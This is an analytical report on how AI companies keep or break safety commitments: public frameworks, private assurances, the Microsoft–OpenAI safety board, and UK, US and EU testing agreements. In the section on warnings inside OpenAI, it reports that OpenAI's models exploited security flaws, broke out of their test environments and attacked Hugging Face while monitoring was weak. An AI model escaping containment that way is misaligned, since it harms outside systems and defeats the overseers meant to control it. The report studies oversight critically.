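The explanation may be reasonable, since a programmer's assistant has fewer occasions to lie about a product. But xAI could have exempted coding models when it wrote the rule, and it didn't. The release breached a threshold that was already very lenient, as anyone could see by comparing two documents xAI had published. The company apparently didn't expect the comparison to harm it much, and nothing suggests that it did. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so xAI didn't risk a fine under it.

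### Google's late documentation

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for all significant new models. At the 2024 Seoul summit, it had also promised to be open about how it was carrying out its safety commitments.

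Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. This was a narrow reading of "release", since millions of people could already use the model. Google published a short model card about three weeks later, after journalists had asked where it was, and critics complained that it contained little about safety. Google added more detail at the end of April. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul.

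This kind of promise fits Schelling's advice because outsiders can see at once whether a document exists, and they noticed the missing model card within days. It is harder to tell whether the attention made Google publish sooner, since the company had said all along that a model card was coming. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks in the same month. The criticism may have helped, but so may Europe's new code of practice.

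### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI promised that over the next four years the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far.

Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the two, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% of computing power it had promised and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

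OpenAI never explained how to calculate the amount of computing it had promised its safety team. It might have owed the team a fifth of its July 2023 chips for the whole four years, or a fixed amount of computing that it could deliver at any time before July 2027, with most of it in the final year. Either amount would have become a much smaller share of OpenAI's computing as the company bought more chips. OpenAI could in theory still provide the computing to other safety researchers before the deadline. But it closed the team after ten months, and it has published no accounts that would show whether anyone else received the computing.

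OpenAI published the text of its commitment but not whether it was complying. The announcement probably helped the company recruit researchers, who had good reason to care about computing power. The public learned about the shortfall only because former employees talked, and by then the team no longer existed.

### What publicity did in each case

Companies that have fallen short of a published promise have usually broken it outright, interpreted it so narrowly that it didn't bind them, fulfilled it late, or openly revised it in advance. Publicity had a different effect in each case.

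| How the company fell short | Case | What publicity did |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 | Exposed it, because xAI published both the threshold and the score |
| Probable breach | OpenAI's computing power for superalignment | Gave former staff and journalists a promise to compare with what the team received |
| Narrow reading | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards | Let a watchdog challenge the reading |
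| Delay | Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exposed it within days and may have shortened it |
| Open revision | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Changed the form of the retreat, because the company had to explain itself |

Publicity prevented none of these failures, but a failure that it did prevent would be much harder to find, because the company would have kept its promise. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the most convincing example, since someone who took part in the work believes it would have been weaker without the public commitment. The safeguards were expensive, but Anthropic could adopt them and still keep up with its competitors. In February 2026 it concluded that it couldn't keep up if it paused for long.

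Publicity may also have made Anthropic abandon its promise sooner. Karnofsky argued against waiting until the last moment, because dropping a commitment just as it became inconvenient would have sent competitors a much worse signal. Without that concern, a company that kept its promise secret could wait to see whether it ever needed to break it.

All of these cases involve public promises. A broken confidential promise would probably have left no public record, so we can't conclude from the number of known failures that public promises are weaker than confidential ones.

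## Private promises inside and between AI companies

Some private promises have become public because someone talked, a reporter saw emails, or a lawsuit forced people to testify. These promises range from a formal contract to remarks in conversation.

### DeepMind's agreement with Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for $600 million in January 2014. DeepMind aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and its founders didn't want Google alone to control it. Mustafa Suleyman was the founder most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*.

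In the year before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement. The agreement would put any AGI DeepMind created under the control of an Ethics Board, Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*. A person familiar with the deal said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of the technology.

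Google made the promise to DeepMind, and the Ethics Board was supposed to enforce it. The companies never named the board's members, though another source told Hodson that all three founders were among them. But after the sale, Google was the only shareholder in DeepMind, and a parent company can usually replace its subsidiary's directors. DeepMind might therefore have struggled to sue Google unless the contract gave the founders or the Ethics Board rights of their own. Nobody has published the contract, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

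The founders also had informal power. Many researchers felt more loyal to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, than to Google, and Google didn't want them to leave for Facebook or Apple. Their loyalty may have protected DeepMind as much as the contract did, but it depended on one person. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

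Nobody has publicly tested the agreement, because it concerns AGI and neither company has announced that it has built any. DeepMind's managers did seek more independence, proposing, among other options, a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021 and that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. It isn't clear whether this board replaced the earlier one. Still, founders who were confident they already controlled AGI would have had less reason to ask for independence.

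The public learned of the contract five years after the sale, from anonymous sources. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI safety board

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a process for reviewing new models together before release. Microsoft wrote in a 2023 account of its safety policies that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review by their Deployment Safety Board. They made this promise to each other before any regulation or public commitment required it. Either company could object if the other skipped a review, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. OpenAI's nonprofit board could also discipline the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

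In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* (reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2024) that some colleagues believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. He also said he had heard that Microsoft didn't get the safety board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

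Microsoft at first said that the tests hadn't used any OpenAI model, according to an early version of the article published in the NZ Herald. It later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

OpenAI's nonprofit directors didn't know about the India test either. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman didn't tell them about it. In winter 2022 he also told them that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This suggests that the safety board didn't automatically approve whatever came before it.

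The nonprofit directors fired Altman in November 2023, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the red flags that led to the firing. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024). A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. Both accounts can be true, since directors can lose trust in an executive who misinforms them about safety reviews.

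Altman's removal as CEO was a severe penalty, but he was back within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. They sided with him over the directors who were trying to hold him to account. They might have acted differently if they had known about the India test, but the directors hadn't explained their reasons in any detail.

### What Anthropic told people about the frontier

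The remarks that Anthropic's critics most often cite as a promise may not have been one. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, has said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the company wouldn't meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen talked with Amodei in October 2022 and came away with a similar impression, that Anthropic would build leading models for safety research but wouldn't release anything better than its competitors already offered.

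Nobody had much power to enforce the assurances. An investor could have declined to put in more money, but others would quickly have stepped in. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. People who had heard the assurances then began comparing recollections online.

Anthropic's published position was narrower than these listeners remember. In a March 2023 essay on its views about AI safety, the company wrote that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It didn't promise to stay behind its competitors, and it argued that safety research needed access to the most advanced models. A month later, TechCrunch reported that a fundraising document described plans for a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the time. Investors who read the document would have had good reason to expect Anthropic to compete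 at the frontier.

Even if the assurance was a promise, Anthropic could argue that launching Claude 3 didn't break it. GPT-4 was already a year old, and OpenAI was presumably working on something better, so Anthropic could say that the launch hadn't *meaningfully* advanced the frontier.

The two recollections are similar enough that Amodei probably did say something like this. But he may have been describing a plan that listeners took as a commitment. One critic says Anthropic's employees considered such assurances vaguer than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its own account of these conversations. If the company benefited from the investors' impression, though, it had some responsibility to correct that impression.

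### The warnings inside OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols as a result. The *New York Times* saw the messages and published the story on September 29, and it also appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

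OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. According to Yang's (2026) summary of the *Times* story for the Chinese news site DoNews, Pusateri also acknowledged a need to improve faster and said OpenAI had already slowed some of its AI development. A month earlier, the company had released a technical report on the attack. The report describes several signs, which OpenAI missed or failed to act on, that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

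It is not clear that anyone broke a rule. The *Times* account doesn't identify an internal policy that required more monitoring or obliged executives to act on the employees' concerns. On the available evidence, the executives ignored advice. OpenAI may have had such a policy that the reporters didn't see, but the employees would presumably have cited it.

Outsiders could compare the attack with a written rule. Fortune (2026) asked safety experts whether the attack meant that OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" level in its published Preparedness Framework. The threshold requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels," and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. He could make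 that demand within weeks, without a leak, because OpenAI had published the threshold.

An internal rule could have helped the two employees even if nobody outside OpenAI had seen it. If the company had required a named person to confirm in writing before each test that monitoring was adequate, the executives would have had to overrule that person or change the rule, instead of just answering an email. They might still have gone ahead, but someone would have had to take responsibility for the decision.

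### Models that companies held back

There are also cases of private restraint, though it is often hard to find the promise behind them.

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It disclosed this in its March 2023 essay, when it was starting to offer Claude to customers. By holding the model back, Anthropic gave up a chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT. The decision also fits what Branwen says Amodei told him that October, so if there was a private commitment, Anthropic kept it for at least a while. But a young company might also have held the model back because it had no product team or wasn't sure people would pay.

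Google's restraint is easier to connect to a rule. Around 2020, two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public try a chatbot they had built. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that executives turned them down several times, at least once because the chatbot didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both researchers left to found their own chatbot company. Google also had a commercial reason to be careful, because a chatbot that made things up could damage its search business. Still, its internal standards seem to have helped keep the chatbot from the public for some time, even though the researchers badly wanted to release it.

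OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after months of safety testing. Microsoft confirms that the joint safety board reviewed the model. Neither company has said whether the board caused any of the delay, and Microsoft ran its unreviewed test in India during the same year.

The evidence in these cases is much weaker than for the Jupiter missiles, where historians have both the private promise and the record of how the government kept it. Showing that a private rule bound an AI company would require the rule itself, evidence that the company wanted to break it, and a record of its decision not to. The case of Google's chatbot comes closest to meeting this standard, because the researchers' frustration shows there was pressure to release it.

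### Why the known cases mislead

The known cases can't show how often companies keep private promises, because these cases aren't a random sample. When a company quietly delays a model to follow an internal rule, journalists have little to report. If it breaks the rule, an employee may resign and talk to a journalist, or a former partner may sue. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often companies break private promises.

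Secrecy also hides failures. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. CryptoSlate recounts that executives told staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI, and the *New York Times* first reported the breach in July 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Some former employees who knew of a broken promise may have kept quiet.

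The sources in the cases above had quite different reasons to talk.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics agreement | Before January 2014 | 2019 | Anonymous insiders |
| Google holds back a chatbot | Around 2020 | 2023 | People familiar with the decision |
| Anthropic holds back Claude | 2022 | 2023 | Anthropic |
| Bing test in India | 2022 | 2024 | A former OpenAI employee |
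| Assurances about the frontier | By 2022 | 2024 | People who heard them |
| Warnings inside OpenAI | Months before July 2026 | September 2026 | Employees |

Anthropic itself disclosed the story that made it look careful. Companies will disclose some of the promises they keep, which biases the known cases in the opposite direction from leaks.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose outsiders know of ten private promises that came under real pressure, and companies broke six of them. Let *r* be how many times more likely a broken promise is to become known than a kept one. Then

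true ratio of broken to kept = (6 / 4) / *r*

If *r* is 6, the true ratio is 0.25, so companies broke 20% of their promises. If *r* is 1, they broke 60%. If companies hide failures so well that *r* is 0.5, they broke 75%. The ten cases are consistent with all three rates, and nobody knows *r* for AI companies.

More leaks wouldn't fix this, because they would come through the same channels. A researcher would need a list of private promises that was drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. An outside reviewer with access to a company's records could compile one, for example by listing every internal release rule in force on a certain date and then checking what happened to each.

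### Arguing about words nobody wrote down

When a promise is public, the two sides at least agree on its wording. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, but they were reading the same sentence, and anyone else could read it and judge for themselves. Fortune (2025) covered a similar dispute, in which OpenAI's former policy lead, Miles Brundage, accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. OpenAI had publicly explained its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, so readers could compare the new account with the old one.

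People first have to establish that a private promise was made. Platformer told readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations from the OpenAI whistleblowers that they would probably be disappointed. It noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was about the Bing test, which Microsoft denied. Kokotajlo turned out to be right, though Platformer's judgment was reasonable on the evidence then available.

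Settling such questions can take a lot of work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying," RTÉ reported. The trial concerned Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Former director Tasha McCauley also said, in a video deposition, that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The jury sided with OpenAI on Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but its verdict didn't settle whether GPT-4 Turbo should have had a safety review.

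A company can avoid much of this trouble by writing a promise down, even if it never publishes it. Google and DeepMind could disagree about what their contract meant, but neither could plausibly deny its existence, whereas Moskovitz has only his memory of what Amodei said. Robert Kennedy understood that a written promise is harder to deny when he handed back Khrushchev's letter about the Jupiter missiles. An investor or employee relying on a private assurance from an AI company could ask for it in writing, and learn something from whether the company agrees.

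## Agreements with governments, confidential and public

A government ought to be better than an investor or an employee at holding an AI company to a private promise. It can hire people to test the company's models, and it has legal powers that no customer has. Since 2023, AI companies have made safety promises to British, American and European authorities. Some of these promises have published texts, and others are almost entirely secret.

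### Early access for Britain

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to giving his government early or priority access to their models for research and safety. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, he said that governments and companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. Britain's new AI Safety Institute would do much of the testing. The government published a short statement about the plan but did not publicly specify which models the companies would hand over, how long before release, or what would happen if a model did badly.

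These gaps soon mattered. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that companies were asking how long the tests would take and how the institute would give feedback. In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. OpenAI and Meta hadn't, although both were about to launch new models, and Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without such testing. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-release testing was hard to do in practice.

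It is hard to say whether anyone broke a promise. Sunak had described what the companies agreed to, but they hadn't published a precise version themselves, and "access" could have meant access to a model already on sale. Journalists could write the story because the promise was publicly known, but they couldn't prove a breach without its precise terms.

Access then improved. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing it in June 2024. Bad press may have helped, though the institute had also had time to hire experts and work out its methods. Britain had no law that could force a company to hand over a model.

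A stronger government can also interfere with a company's promise to another government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, because "they're American companies."

### The American testing agreements

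OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so either side could presumably withdraw without being sued. The public knows roughly what the memoranda cover, but neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the full text.

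Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the companies signed during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial California bill. The threat of a law may have made a voluntary agreement more attractive. But California's governor vetoed the bill a month later, and both companies kept cooperating. Free testing by experts and a good relationship with a potential customer gave them other reasons to do so.

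The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center's recruitment page, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, still describes companies' participation as voluntary.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department said it had also updated the OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed,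 and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The government then made the program less public. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website within a week. In June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, officials including the national cyber director told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, though it could still test models and share results inside the government. That month, Senator Ted Budd argued in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the center's research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks.

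The tests have changed some products. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with another trick could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of those reports led to fixes.

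These results are useful, but a one-day repair is a small burden for a company. We can't tell from them whether OpenAI would have delayed a launch for months because of a government test. No company appears to have publicly attributed a long delay to a bad result under these agreements. When the American and British institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, both models were already on sale.

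### A testing framework the public can't read

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second arrangement for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. Agencies would develop classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models met a classified threshold. The government would then ask for up to 30 days of access to those models before companies released them to selected "trusted partners." According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

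The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Some details have leaked. Three people told Politico anonymously that the framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

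A company that agrees to this is making an if-then commitment whose condition is secret. A decent argument for the secrecy is that a company that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold. But if a powerful model goes on sale without a review, outsiders can't tell whether it fell below the threshold or the company refused to take part. The promise is also weak, because the company only has to provide access to the model and can release it whatever the tests find.

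The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes having the assessments checked by federally funded research centers, which already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money.

The government changed two releases that June, before the framework existed. Gao (2026), in an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take offline two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials individually approved some of them.

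Anthropic was following an order, and OpenAI was responding to a government that had just demonstrated its power, so neither case shows a company keeping a safety promise. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the program is nominally voluntary, but a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it was using and questioned the basis for the order to Anthropic.

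### Confidential reports to the European Union

The European Union backs its confidential reports with a law. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a company can show that it complies by following a code of practice published that July. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

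The safety chapter covers the most capable models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signatories send three main kinds of document to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

- Their full safety framework, within five business days of adopting or updating it.
- A Model Report for each new model, normally by the time it goes on the market. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and includes test results, safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the full report within 15 business days.
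- Reports of serious incidents. The first is due within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a major security breach such as stolen weights, and up to 15 days for some other harms.

Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. They may remove details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish the framework itself and keeps only some of their other filings confidential.

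The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The Commission can also fine a company for misleading the office in a confidential document.

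A signatory may leave the code, but it would still have to comply with the law another way, as Meta must. This gives the European arrangement a much firmer basis than the American memoranda, and the Commission can impose fines even if no one outside it has read the Model Report.

The European system still doesn't give officials a veto before release. A company can hand over its report and launch the model on the same day. The company also defines much of what counts as an acceptable risk, so it can choose vague wording, as companies do in their public frameworks. Unlike the public, the office can privately demand something more precise. But outsiders can hardly tell how often it does, or whether any company has changed a release as a result.

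### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump published an agreement with six companies called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, was not among them.

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of control and audit in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

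1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

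The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies accepted them regardless. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and no penalties. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

Supporters of the accord disagreed about its purpose. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility." In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*,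 saw the accord as a sign that the United States would continue to rely on self-regulation.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on December 3, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them that evening. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took part in its place. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

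| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check the company's compliance |

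The deadlines make the accord easier to check. By February, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is and whether the board committee has met. Schelling's advice to tie promises to visible deeds applies well here, provided the companies answer.

But most of these steps are only preparation, and a company could meet every deadline without changing how it releases a model. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and companies must hire them a month before they need to have any standards for an auditor to check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that companies "committed to" having the standards but only "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

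Some signatories were already doing part of this. OpenAI announced its four outside assessors in November, and Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. If these two companies meet the December deadline, the accord may be only a small part of the reason. Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceX would be better tests of whether the accord binds anyone, especially if they had no similar plans before September.

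As of early December, none of the deadlines had passed.

### What gives a government leverage

A government can hold a company to an agreement only if the company has something to lose by leaving it.

| Agreement | Can the company walk away? | Main source of leverage | Does the leverage depend on publicity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British access promises, 2023 | Yes | Embarrassment and goodwill | Mostly |
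| US testing agreements | Yes, on paper | Federal contracts, export controls and the threat of law | Only the threat of law does |
| US testing framework, 2026 | Yes, on paper | Federal contracts and export controls | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, but the AI Act still applies | Fines and orders to withdraw a model | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | Yes | Embarrassment, presidential displeasure and the threat of law | Mostly |

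American officials probably have more power over AI companies than their voluntary agreements suggest. In the earlier example, a confidential contract with a penalty of 90 was enough to make a company hold back a model that had failed its test. A credible threat to cancel federal contracts worth the same amount would work just as well, even if the public never knew about the promise, the test or the threat.

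But officials can use the same threat for other purposes. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to Claude because it feared the military would use the model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon denies that it would. The administration then moved to ban the company from federal business, according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*. The government was using its buying power to punish a company for keeping a restriction. A company that depends on federal contracts might drop a safeguard to keep them, just as it would respect a test to keep them.

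The dispute didn't end cooperation on testing. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because criminals might use it to find software flaws. Clark said he had been discussing the model with the administration despite the ban. The company evidently had reasons other than sales to talk to the government.

The threat of a new law works differently because it depends partly on publicity. Legislators are more likely to act if they can point to a promise that a company broke. The reference to future legislation could give the accord some force, since a missed deadline would be easy to describe in a hearing. But the threat isn't very convincing from a president who has resisted new safety rules and praised self-policing. If Congress treats the accord as a substitute for legislation, signing it may even have reduced the pressure on the companies.

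The European arrangement best supports the view that a private commitment can bind. It has a specific text, an official who receives it and a large penalty, none of which requires a public audience. It also supports the view that penalties matter most, because without the AI Act the Model Reports would differ little from the American memoranda. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, though, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

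### What inspectors see and what the public learns

Confidentiality lets inspectors do tests that would otherwise be dangerous or impossible. Companies often give CAISI versions of their models that lack safeguards. They won't publish these versions, since anyone could then use them to get help with a weapon. OpenAI also gave the British institute unpublished details of its safeguards, which made the weaknesses easier to find. Publishing a full report on those weaknesses before OpenAI fixed them would have helped attackers.

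Governments also have their own secrets to protect. An inspector who knows how real weapons programs work can write better test questions about them, but can't publish the questions or explain exactly why an answer is alarming. The classified settings in the CAISI agreements make this kind of test possible. A company may also be more candid if competitors can't use a bad result in their advertising.

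The main argument against confidentiality is that the public can't distinguish testing from endorsement. Suppose a government tests ten models and finds serious problems in three. It has no power to stop a release and publishes nothing. The companies release all ten, and each can truthfully say that the government tested its model. A customer who hears this about one of the models should still think it has a 30% chance of having a serious problem, the same as if nobody had tested it.

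If the companies privately fixed two of the three, the chance would fall to 10%. The tests would have done a lot of good, but the customer couldn't know that. Britain's institute tried early on to prevent misunderstandings by explaining that it was not a regulator and couldn't declare a model safe, but a company's customers may not notice that disclaimer.

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the inspectors are independent. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reports that in November 2026 officials at CAISI's successor had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It also notes concerns about the center's independence. A White House that wants American companies to stay ahead of China has a reason to play down a bad result. It could also exaggerate one to punish a company it dislikes. If the center were still publishing its evaluations,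 outside experts could look for signs of either.

Governments could resolve much of the conflict between these arguments by separating the agreement from the test results. A government could publish the terms of access, list the models it tested, and state whether each company supplied what it had promised, without revealing any questions or weaknesses. It could also disclose when a company released a model against its inspectors' advice. The White House has classified its benchmarks and thresholds, and there are good reasons to keep those secret. But according to Constantin, the framework itself isn't classified, and the case for withholding it is much weaker.

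## Do competitors respond to a safety commitment?

A company that holds back a dangerous model protects people only from that model. If a competitor releases a similar one a month later, the protection lasts only a month. Many supporters of safety commitments therefore hope that one company's promise will persuade others to be more careful.

### Two companies that can pace or race

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to race or to pace, meaning to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. The numbers are made up and combine each company's profits with its share of the harm if something goes badly wrong.

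| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | 3 each | Company 0, rival 4 |
| **Company races** | Company 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies do better if they both pace their development than if they both race, but whatever one company does, the other does better by racing.

Suppose the company publicly promises to pace no matter what, and everyone believes it. The rival gets 3 if it paces and 4 if it races, so it races. The company keeps its promise and gets 0. Making the promise harder to break wouldn't help, because it would only make the rival more confident that racing is safe.

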